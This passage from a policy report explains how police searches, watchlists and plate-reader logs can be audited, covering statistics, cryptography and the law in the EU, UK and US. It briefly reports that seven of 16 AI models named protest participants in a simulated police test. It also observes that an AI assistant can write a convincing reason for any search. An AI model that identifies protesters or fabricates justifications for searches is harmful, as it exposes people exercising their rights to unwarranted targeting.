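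Each model tried each task only once, in a simulated city, and real detectives would probably check a name before acting on it. But the test shows that who becomes a target can depend on which model the police buy. When the researchers asked for the participants in a protest, seven of the 16 models submitted names, while GPT-6 Astra refused to search because political participation is sensitive.

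AI assistants also make searches harder to count. If officers ask 50,000 questions a year and each leads to 40 database queries, the city could report either 50,000 searches or two million. The log should link every query to the question that started it, so that auditors can sample questions and read all the queries each one led to. Officers should write down the evidence themselves, because an assistant can produce a convincing reason for any search.

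### Check a random sample against the case files

The auditors draw 300 searches at random. For each one, a clerk assembles the case file as it stood just before the search. Two reviewers separately judge whether the facts in the file justified the search. They do not see what the search found, because they would probably be more lenient if they knew that it had led to a gunman. A third reviewer settles any disagreements. For list entries, reviewers also check whether the grounds for listing the person still hold, since many of the New York gang entries that police removed in 2025 were out of date.

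Case files vary a great deal. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), a study of charging decisions, used 819 public records requests to collect 4,879 police reports from 42 American states. The other eight states prohibited releasing such records. The reports ranged from one page to 168, and their narrative sections ranged from three words to more than 15,000. If a file is almost empty, reviewers should record that it contains no grounds for the search and count it separately from files that show the search was wrong.

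Suppose the reviewers find nothing wrong with any of the 300 searches. If 1% of all searches were bad, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditors can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all searches are bad. But 1% of a million searches is 10,000, so the city could still have thousands of bad ones.

To lower that limit to 1,000 bad searches, the reviewers would need a clean sample of about 3,000, which would take each reviewer 1,000 hours at 20 minutes per search. The calculation also assumes that they never miss a bad search. If they miss one in five, a clean sample of 300 shows only that there are fewer than about 12,500 bad searches.

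If the reviewers find three bad searches among the 300, the best estimate is 10,000 bad searches across the city, but the true number could plausibly be from about 2,000 to 29,000. A sample of 300 gives a much narrower range for the watchlist, which has only 10,000 people on it. If all 300 sampled entries are sound, probably no more than about 100 people are on the list without grounds.

Random samples are unlikely to catch individual offenders. If one officer ran seven improper searches in a year, a sample of 300 from a million searches has about a 0.2% chance of including any of them. Reviewing 20 searches by each of the 1,000 staff would raise the chance to only about 13%, and the team would have to read 20,000 files.

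### Let the data explain the routine searches

Hospitals have a similar problem, because thousands of staff can open almost any patient's record. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) tried to find the reason for each access in the hospital's own data, so that auditors could concentrate on those with no apparent reason.

The method looks for a chain of records linking the patient to the employee who opened the file. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her record. An appointment with another doctor explains it only if other data show that the two doctors work together. Each type of chain is an *explanation template*, which software can apply to the whole log. The software can also find new templates by looking for chains that explain many accesses, and an administrator then decides whether they make sense.

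The researchers tested this on a week of data from the University of Michigan's hospitals, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 staff. Four simple templates explained 90% of the accesses. Three covered cases where the patient had an appointment, visit or document with the employee who opened the record. The fourth covered repeat accesses, where the employee had opened the same record before. Repeats made up most of the log, and the other three templates explained only 11% of first-time accesses.

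This was partly because hospitals book appointments with doctors, while nurses and other colleagues also open the records. So the researchers grouped staff who had opened the same patients' records over six days. One group matched the cancer centre, and another combined psychiatric staff with the medical students working with them that week. On the seventh day, templates that used these groups helped explain more than 94% of all accesses.

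However, a broad template can also explain accesses that should worry an auditor. The researchers mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses that paired staff and patients at random. Using data on appointments, visits and documents, about 93% of the first-time accesses that the group templates explained were real. When the researchers added laboratory, medication and radiology data, this fell to 66%. Random pairs are also easier to catch than a nurse who looks up a neighbour whom her own department is treating.

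Even if 94% of accesses were explained, a hospital with 4.5 million accesses a week would have about 270,000 left to explain. Maize Analytics, a company that grew out of this work, advertised a product that filters out 95–99% of accesses, according to Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017).

For plate searches, a template could require that the vehicle already appear in the file of an open case assigned to the officer. The Tooele County detective's search would have failed this test because he cited a closed case.

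Police would have to change the hospital method in at least two ways. They should not accept an officer's earlier search for someone as the explanation for a later one, because an officer who looks up his former girlfriend 300 times would then have 299 explained searches. The record that explains a search should be older than the search and created by someone else, because the officer could otherwise add her plate to a case file before looking it up. Grouping colleagues by whom they search for is also risky. If a gang unit routinely looks up every teenager on an estate, the software would learn to treat those searches as normal.

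The method would probably also explain fewer police searches, since many begin with a tip-off before any file exists. Suppose it explains 900,000 of the million. The reviewers could then check 300 of the 100,000 unexplained searches and 300 of the explained ones. If 30 of the unexplained sample were bad, there would be about 10,000 bad searches in that group. Even if none of the explained sample were bad, the explained group could still contain up to about 9,000 bad searches, so the reviewers should check both groups.

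### Look for what a sample would miss

Some kinds of misuse follow patterns that software can search for across the entire log.

**Family and colleagues.** UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes how a hospital network in North Carolina links personnel data with its access logs to flag staff who look up co-workers, relatives, neighbours or well-known people. A police force could check the plates its staff search for against their households' cars. This check would have flagged the detective in Milton, Georgia, the first time he searched for his wife's plate. A flag is only a reason to ask questions, since officers' relatives can also be victims of crime. Personnel files rarely name former partners, so the force also needs a safe way for people to complain.

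Auditors should count how often each user searches for the same person over several years. Seven searches in a week may come from a busy investigation, but seven over two years with no open case need explaining.

**Protected activity.** Officers can avoid typing "protest", so auditors should look at the time and place instead. They could review every search that covered cameras near a demonstration, place of worship or abortion clinic while people were gathering there. Some of these searches will concern an assault in the crowd, but those should have a case file that includes a victim or witness.

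Software that looks for unusual behaviour in general is less reliable. Suppose 50 of the million searches were made to stalk someone, and the software catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of ordinary searches. Reviewers would have to read about 10,000 flagged searches to find the 45 made for stalking. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* notes that researchers have rarely tested such tools on real access logs.

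### Compare places and groups

The auditors then count how often the cameras record people in each neighbourhood, how many residents are on the watchlist, and how many stops follow. If the records are good enough, they can apply the statistical tests used for police stops. But they should treat searches that return many people separately, and count everyone returned, not only the person the officer wanted. The search for white vans had one suspect and returned 11 vehicles, so up to ten innocent drivers appeared on a detective's screen.

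A random sample may contain too few people from a small group. If 10% of searches concern one minority, a sample of 300 will include about 30 of those searches. Even if all 30 were justified, the true rate of bad searches for that group could still be almost 10%. The auditors should therefore draw extra searches for smaller groups, then adjust for the extra searches when they estimate the citywide rate.

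Auditors should also look at who is on the list, even when the software works well. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) did this for programs that recognise celebrities. The researchers tested Clarifai's and Microsoft's programs on photographs of 80 famous people, and both named at least 95% correctly. But they estimated that 74% of the people on Clarifai's list of celebrities were white, compared with 37% on Microsoft's. The accuracy test would not have revealed this difference. Amazon did not release its list, so the researchers could not check it.

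Raji and colleagues also warn that collecting data for an audit can harm the people it is meant to protect. An audit file would show whom the police had searched for and perhaps those people's ethnicity, information a stalker or a corrupt officer would want. The auditors should therefore work on the police force's own computers, collect ethnicity only for the sample, and delete the personal details when the audit is over.

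### Publish, correct, notify and repeat

The published report should include the rules for searches and listings, the sample sizes, the share without adequate grounds and the uncertainty in that share. For example, if 12 of 300 searches lacked adequate grounds, the report would give a rate of 4% and a likely range of about 2% to 7%, or 20,000 to 70,000 searches a year. Reporting only "96% compliant" would make the same result sound much better.

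When reviewers find a groundless entry, the force has to delete every copy, including those it shared with other agencies. It also has to find out what happened because of the entry. If officers stopped the woman at the station four times, removing her name does not remove the notes from those stops, which another officer might later use as evidence against her.

The force should normally tell people about bad searches and listings once doing so can no longer damage an investigation. It should plan carefully how to reach them. If an officer has been tracking his wife, a letter to their shared address could put her in danger.

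The next audit needs a fresh sample to find out whether anything has improved. Suppose bad searches fall from 12 in 300 to six in 300. A difference that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time if nothing had changed. To have a good chance of detecting a real fall from 4% to 2%, the auditors would need about 1,100 searches in each audit.

There is some evidence that examining procedures changes behaviour. Raji and colleagues cite studies of tax audits in Australia and Malaysia. The audits looked at how companies handled their taxes as well as the documents they submitted, and the companies later paid more tax.

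### Auditing a secret list

For a secret watchlist, inspectors with security clearance can follow the same procedure and publish the rates without naming anyone. They should draw the sample themselves so the agency cannot choose its best files. But the agency could still rewrite a weak file before the inspectors open it, and the public could not tell.

A cryptographic *commitment* can help inspectors check whether an agency has changed its reasons for listing someone. When the agency lists a person, it calculates a string of characters from the entry and its reasons, and publishes the string with the date. Nobody can work out the reasons from the string, but if the agency later shows inspectors different reasons, those reasons will not match the string.

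Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system like this for sealed court orders that let US police demand data from technology companies. Judges publish a cryptographic commitment to each order. The police then publish a mathematical proof that their demand matches an order, without revealing the target. The company does the same for the data it hands over. They cite a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on someone she was romantically interested in. In their system, she could not have produced a valid proof, because no judge would have published a commitment to the forged order.

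The system can also calculate public totals without collecting the secret numbers in one place. Suppose three police divisions have 40, 25 and 10 groundless entries on their lists. Each division splits its number into three parts that look meaningless on their own and sends one part to each of three trustees.

| | Trustee 1 | Trustee 2 | Trustee 3 | Secret number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division A | 17 | 90 | −67 | 40 |
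| Division B | −30 | 12 | 43 | 25 |
| Division C | 51 | −60 | 19 | 10 |
| Trustee's total | 38 | 42 | −5 | 75 |

The trustees publish only their own totals, which add up to 75. No trustee can work out any division's number from the parts it receives. In the version for the courts, judges would split their figures among 12 appeals courts, and the figures would stay secret as long as one of the 12 was honest and secure. In tests with invented data, the courts' share of the work took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges. Counting how many judges had exceeded a given number of orders took tens of minutes in the larger tests.

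In 2018 the system was a proof of concept, and the team was exploring whether to build a prototype with federal judges, according to MIT News. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot ensure that a log matches what happened. If the police and a company agreed to publish nothing, the system would not detect the agreement. The decoy test can find software that fails to log, but it cannot find people who agree to work outside the software.

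### Searching a network without exposing bystanders

Investigators often look for suspects among the contacts of people they already suspect. Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search*, asked whether investigators could do this without revealing the contacts of innocent people.

Suppose a priest knows members of two criminal groups that have no contact with each other. Police find one group, notice that the priest knows several of its members, investigate him and so discover the other group. When the police announce the arrests, someone who knows how they search might work out that the priest connects the two groups.

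In the researchers' method, investigators follow links freely within a group. When they have to look for a new group, software scores each remaining person by the number of contacts they share with known suspects. It then adds random noise, typically about 20 points either way, and the investigators start with the highest scores. The noise makes it hard to tell whether any one person's contacts led to the new group. If the search finds five groups, a bystander's contacts can change the probability that it produces any particular list of suspects by at most 22%.

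The researchers tested this on a network of 235,710 film actors, with artificially chosen suspects. The noisy search usually found almost as many suspects as one without noise. The gap was largest when the suspects belonged to several medium-sized groups.

This protects innocent people from what the results might reveal, but investigators still look into their lives. The method would even give a perfect privacy score to a police force that secretly investigated the entire population, because the list of suspects would not depend on anyone's contacts. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge this, so they limit the number of investigations. An audit should therefore report how many innocent people police investigated for each suspect they found. The method also assumes that every investigation is secret and reaches the right answer, but a target audit is needed because some investigations don't reach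 the right answer.

### Invented reasons and bad rules

An officer who wants to search for a former partner can write that an anonymous caller saw her car near a burglary. The file would look sound, and reviewers could not trace the caller. The force can make this harder by having call handlers record tips before anyone acts on them. Auditors can also compare officers. If one cites anonymous tips in 60% of searches and colleagues in the same job cite them in 5%, reviewers should look at that officer's work more closely. They could also phone some named witnesses in the sampled files. A careful liar who uses a real tip about a real burglary might still go undetected.

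The procedure also checks searches against rules that may be bad. School residency checks like Buford's will pass wherever the rules allow them. Reviewers could judge separately whether each search met the rule and whether its reason was serious enough to justify looking up someone's movements. Suppose 294 of the 300 searches met the rule, but 90 of those were residency checks that the reviewers thought too trivial. If the auditors published only the 98% compliance rate, the city would have no reason to change the rule.

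## Who can carry out or compel such an audit?

The reviewers in that imaginary city would have to read case files that police rarely show to outsiders, and someone would need the power to make the police act on the findings. Five kinds of auditor have done parts of this work, but each lacks access, independence or power.

| Auditor | What it can see | How independent it is | What it can force |
|---|---|---|---|
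| The agency itself | Every log, case file and officer | Not at all | Discipline, deletions and new rules |
| Inspectors general and regulators | Most files, sometimes secret ones | Fairly, if politicians don't control the budget or appointments | Often only a reply, though some can ban a system |
| Courts | Records that bear on one case | Very | Binding orders on the points the parties raise |
| Outside researchers and journalists | Whatever records laws or leaks release | Very | Nothing directly |
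| The supplier | Accounts and payments, sometimes the searches | Little, because the agency is its customer | The end of its own service |

An agency can audit itself quickly, but it chooses where to look. New York's police found forgotten entries in their gang database only after inspectors asked for missing forms. The inspectors could read the files but could not make the police accept all their recommendations. Some regulators have more power. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, secured a five-year ban on Rite Aid's use of facial recognition for surveillance.

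Courts can make officials answer questions under oath, which is how Rahinah Ibrahim learned that an FBI agent had misread a form. But someone first has to know enough to sue, and judges can disagree, as they have over whether searching Section 702 data for an American requires a warrant. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), the trial judge who required one in 2025 compared such a search to searching a phone that police have lawfully seized. The court that supervises the programme takes a different view.

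Researchers and journalists found the protest searches in the plate-reader logs, but they can't open the case files behind those searches. They also take legal risks. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, subpoenaed civil society groups that had scrutinised it.

### What makes an outside audit effective

Raji and colleagues studied fields with a longer history of auditing, such as accounting, pollution control and food safety, and found that who chooses and pays the auditor matters more than whether the audit is called "third party". If a police force picks the auditor, sets the questions and controls the report, the audit may be no better than one the force does itself.

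The best evidence on payment is a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, in which auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a central fund instead of by the firms they inspected. Similarly, drivers who can choose who inspects their car tend to pick lenient inspectors. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. However, an inspector who returns also learns how the business works, and the evidence on forcing auditors to rotate is mixed.

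For police, this suggests that an oversight body should choose the auditors and pay them from a fund that every force pays into. It should also let them draw samples without warning. Patients at 205 English hospitals found the wards cleaner during inspection periods, and a force that knew which 300 searches the auditors would read could similarly tidy those files first.

Two auditors can also judge the same facts differently. In one study, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent, which supports having two reviewers read each police file.

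Complaints can help auditors decide where to look, since complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' later inspection results. But people in poor and minority neighbourhoods complain less about some problems, and people on a secret watchlist may not know they have anything to complain about, so auditors of watchlists can't wait for complaints.

Publishing results improved food businesses' compliance in one study and made no difference in others. The body that inspects American audit firms compromises by keeping some faults private and publishing them only if the firm has not fixed them within 12 months. Under a similar deadline, the public would have learned sooner that New York's police were not notifying the parents of children they had listed.

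All of this evidence comes from other fields. Raji and colleagues also warn that the parts may work only together. For example, wide access may achieve little if the auditor is not independent.

A New York City law on hiring software shows what can happen when nobody checks whether audits take place. Since 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose staff have had to publish an independent bias audit. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so outsiders can't tell which ones did.

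### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act classes remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces at a distance, as "high-risk" where it doesn't ban it. The software must log four things.

| What the log must record | What it would show about the woman at the station |
|---|---|
| When each use began and ended | The hours that the van was there |
| The reference database | The watchlist that included her photograph |
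| The input that led to a match | The camera's picture of her face |
| The people who verified the result | The officers who agreed that it was her |

An auditor could use this log to check the match and find the officers, but not to learn why she was on the list. The logging duty therefore covers only accuracy and paperwork. The reasons for listing her would be in the police file, if anywhere.

The Act's limits on live identification in public places do reach the choice of targets. Police may use it only for three purposes:

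- to look for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent an imminent threat to someone's life or a terrorist attack;
- to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, though in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. Each country must also pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. London's police can put someone on a watchlist for stealing a sandwich, or scan a high street to check on people on bail, but police could do neither under these rules. However, the Act does not require anyone to check a random sample of the watchlist entries afterwards.

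The rules for searching recorded footage are looser. Police need approval within 48 hours to search for a particular suspect, but not for the first attempt to identify someone from facts directly linked to a crime. They must record each search in the case file and show these records to regulators on request. An auditor could start with these records.

The Act also bans predictions that a particular person will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. This also restricts the choice of targets, but the word "solely" leaves room for argument. In Chicago, headquarters staff used their own intelligence to change some names on the list of likely victims. A European police force that did the same with a list of likely offenders could argue that it had not relied on profiling alone. The ban does not cover software like PredPol, which scores places.

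The bans have applied since February 2025, but the logging duty has not started. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date for stand-alone systems, including those for biometrics, law enforcement and border management, is 2 December 2027, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that a grace period may give some existing systems longer. The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for national security, so it would not cover a terrorist watchlist of that kind.

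### Britain's planned law

The UK Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a law covering police and other public bodies, and a single independent regulator that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. It responds to the department's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), which asked the public how to regulate facial recognition while police were already using it. The consultation closed on 12 February 2026, with a response due within 12 weeks, but the response appeared on 4 November, almost nine months after the close.

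*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026) describes a proposal for independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, which would improve accuracy audits. It also describes a proposed rule that police use must be "intelligence led" and proportionate. This rule would affect who is scanned, because officers could deploy the technology only where they believe wanted people could be present.

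That second test may be easy to pass. The Met's lists include about 17,000 people, and an officer could honestly believe that one of them might walk down almost any busy street in London. A stricter rule would require evidence that particular people on the list are likely to be at that place.

The regulator could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, wants it to have audit and inspection powers too. He said on 17 November that the plans did not explain how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, or whether the regulator would have enough money (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026)). The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament.

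A regulator with audit powers could examine the cases behind the successes that ministers cite. The Home Office says that police stopped 86 registered sex offenders at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival and arrested seven for breaches. An auditor could ask why officers had listed the other 79, what happened during those stops, and whether police had stopped the same people the year before.

Campaigners disagree about whether to copy the EU's approach. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) favours the EU's use of listed purposes and independent approval. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warns that the EU's safeguards are vague and that police could get around them in many situations. Both concerns matter for an audit, because reviewers can't enforce a purpose that the law defines loosely.

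### American rules on plate searches

The national association of state legislatures counts at least 28 US states with laws on licence plate readers, according to State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State* (2026). Lawmakers in several places have struggled to agree on stronger rules. California's legislature has now failed five times to regulate Flock's cameras, according to LAist's *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026).

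Virginia's license plate reader law, which took effect in July 2025, comes close to requiring a target audit. Under the Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies*, police can search plate data only when they reasonably suspect a crime, or are investigating a missing or endangered person or human trafficking. Alerts can also cover stolen vehicles and people with outstanding warrants. The search log must show who searched, when, the plate or other detail they searched for, the purpose, and the case or call number. Police must audit their use of the system at least every 30 days.

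The law also makes it a crime to deliberately search for a forbidden purpose, and prosecutors can't use evidence from an unlawful search. A police force could not check job applicants' cars, for example, and a detective who tracked his girlfriend's husband would risk prosecution.

The police do the monthly audits themselves, and the law exempts the logs from public records requests. Reporters and campaigners elsewhere have used such requests to find searches about protests and abortion. The exemption protects suspects' privacy and live investigations, but the state could protect both by releasing logs after a delay with the plates removed. Police must also delete logs after two years unless they are needed for a case. If an officer looked up his wife seven times over three years, an auditor might see only some of the searches.

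Virginia requires each police force to publish a yearly report on the number and purpose of its license plate searches. The report must give the race of drivers stopped after an alert and of suspects charged as a result of a search, but not of everyone whose plate officers looked up. Suppose a force searches 1,000 plates, half of them belonging to Black drivers, in a county where a tenth of drivers are Black. If the searches lead to charges against 20 people, two of them Black, the report will show that a tenth of those charged were Black, but not that half the plates searched belonged to Black drivers.

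Compliance has been poor so far. A state commission's January 2026 report found that 33 departments kept plate data for longer than the 21 days allowed, and that some had shared data illegally, according to Carscoops (2026). Nearly a third of the state's 361 police agencies did not answer the compulsory survey. The law was only about six months old, so some departments may still have been adapting, but the state cannot use the survey to check agencies that do not answer it.

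Washington State passed a similar law in March 2026. According to Goldstein-Street's *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026), police can use the readers for felonies and gross misdemeanours, stolen cars, people with arrest warrants, and missing or endangered people, with some exceptions. They can share the data only in court proceedings, and they must register, report on and audit their systems, according to RANGE Media's *Law of the land* (2026). The Washington Senate Democrats' *License plate surveillance bill passes Senate* (2026) says the bill requires a log of all access. These rules cover whom police may target, but the law also limits public access to plate data, according to *Closing the Blinds* (2026) from MRSC, an advice service for local governments. Much of the checking in both states therefore depends on officials.

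### Federal rules on high-impact AI

In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office gave US federal agencies a year to start testing "high-impact" AI before use, assessing its impact, monitoring it, training staff and giving people a way to appeal. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memo presumes that this includes uses such as identifying suspects and forecasting crime.

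These steps mostly concern whether the AI works and whether the agency has done its paperwork. An impact assessment could ask who is on a watchlist, but the memo does not require a check of individual entries. It does not bind local police, and it exempts national security systems. An agency could also argue that a face match is only a lead and that an officer's judgement is the principal basis for a stop.

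Some of the most harmful systems in this field contain little or no AI, so rules that apply only to AI would miss most gang databases and the FBI's searches for Americans. Surveillance law created the duty to audit the FBI's searches, and Virginia's rules apply to license plate searches regardless of how the software works.

### What a supplier can see

A company that rents storage to a police force or army can see how much storage its customer uses, where the data sit, and which services the customer pays for. It normally can't read the stored files without permission. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers may be able to see the questions and answers, depending on the contract. If the customer runs the model on its own computers, the supplier may see nothing. Virginia law lets a license-plate-reader company look at data and logs only when the police ask for maintenance or quality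 checks. This protects drivers from the company, but it also prevents the company from searching the logs on its own initiative for users who are stalking someone.

Microsoft's 2025 reviews showed how much a cloud supplier can learn about what customers do with its technology. In May, it said that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. In August, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's cloud.

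Microsoft ordered a second review, led by an outside law firm. In September it said it had found evidence for parts of the report and had switched off certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The reviewers relied on the company's business records and did not read the customer's data. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere.

The review had consequences and concerned who was targeted, since the objection was to recording a whole population's calls. But journalists with inside sources had to prompt it, and losing one supplier did not end the surveillance.

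### AI companies' rules and bans

OpenAI's usage rules forbid live face identification in public places for law enforcement, and predictions of crime based solely on profiling. Anthropic's general rules bar predictive policing and tracking people without their consent, though Anthropic can agree to different terms with governments. The companies check their own records for violations. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of trips by Uyghurs and other people considered high-risk.

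In that case the user stated the target in the request, so a supplier could judge it without testing accuracy. A request to summarise ten people's phone records is harder to judge, because a detective and a stalker would ask for the same thing and the supplier has no case file to check. The supplier also decides what to publish, so its reports can't show how much surveillance it missed or allowed.

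Suppliers can also study how people use a model without reading individual conversations. In a method that Anthropic described in 2024, one of its models summarises each conversation without private details, then groups similar summaries. Staff see only groups above a minimum size. This might reveal that thousands of users were asking about protesters, but it would hide one detective who asked about his former wife, because a single case would be too small a group.

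### The dispute over domestic surveillance

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US defence department fell out over whether a supplier could rule out some targets in advance. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

The department said that mass domestic surveillance was already illegal and that it had no interest in it. It also said that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Anthropic replied that the law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

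At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the defence department. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

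The department's strongest point is that voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and that suppliers with different rules would impose different limits on the same agency. Anthropic's strongest point is that "lawful" can cover a great deal when the law is old. Even if Anthropic had got its terms, it would have needed a way to learn that an agency had broken them, especially on a classified network. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, wants Congress to settle part of the question by requiring warrants for searches of Americans' messages in the Section 702 data, which would bind agencies whichever model they bought.

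### Do audits make bad systems look acceptable?

Some critics think better audits are the wrong goal. Schwartz and Alajaji (2026), in *EFF’s State Legislative Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance*, call plate-reader networks "an inherently dangerous infrastructure of mass surveillance". Even if every search were justified, the cameras would still record the journeys of people nobody suspects. A good audit result could then help police and suppliers defend the network.

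Clearview AI has already advertised an accuracy test selectively. The company claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a method devised by the ACLU, while it faced legal action in several places over how it had collected images of people's faces. A supplier could advertise a target audit just as selectively.

An audit can also come too late to influence the main decision. In *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (2026), PROBabLE Futures, a research project on AI in policing, notes that British ministers announced an expansion of facial recognition while still consulting on the rules, and asks for reassurance that the expansion is not already settled. The government has since described an £11 million investment to triple the number of camera vans.

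Audits have provided much of the evidence against these systems. EFF, which wants to end plate-reader networks, relied on search logs to show how police had used the networks. Los Angeles suspended its points programme while the inspector general was reviewing it, and Chicago's gang database closed after two critical reports. *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (Alajaji and Schwartz, 2026) describes state action against the networks after years of local campaigns to remove cameras. Without logs, those campaigns would have had to rely mostly on individual stories.

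The evidence is mixed. New York's gang database still exists, and its better paperwork may make it harder to abolish. Nobody has counted how many systems audits have helped to close or to preserve, so which effect is more common remains a matter of judgement.

Auditors can reduce the risk by deciding before they start what result would lead them to recommend closing the system. They should also measure its benefits and how many people it scans. The Border Force pilot at Holyhead scanned thousands of faces and found no matches. Auditors who looked only at stops would have passed it, but auditors who compared scans with matches would have questioned why it existed. Raji and colleagues also propose a public register of audit results, which would make it harder for a company to quote only the favourable ones.

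Legislators who object to scanning everyone can ban it without waiting for an audit, because their objection doesn't depend on an error rate. They would still need auditors afterward to check whether police comply. Washington State, for example, has forbidden police to share license plate data with other agencies outside court proceedings, but without a complete log it would be hard to find out whether police had stopped sharing it.
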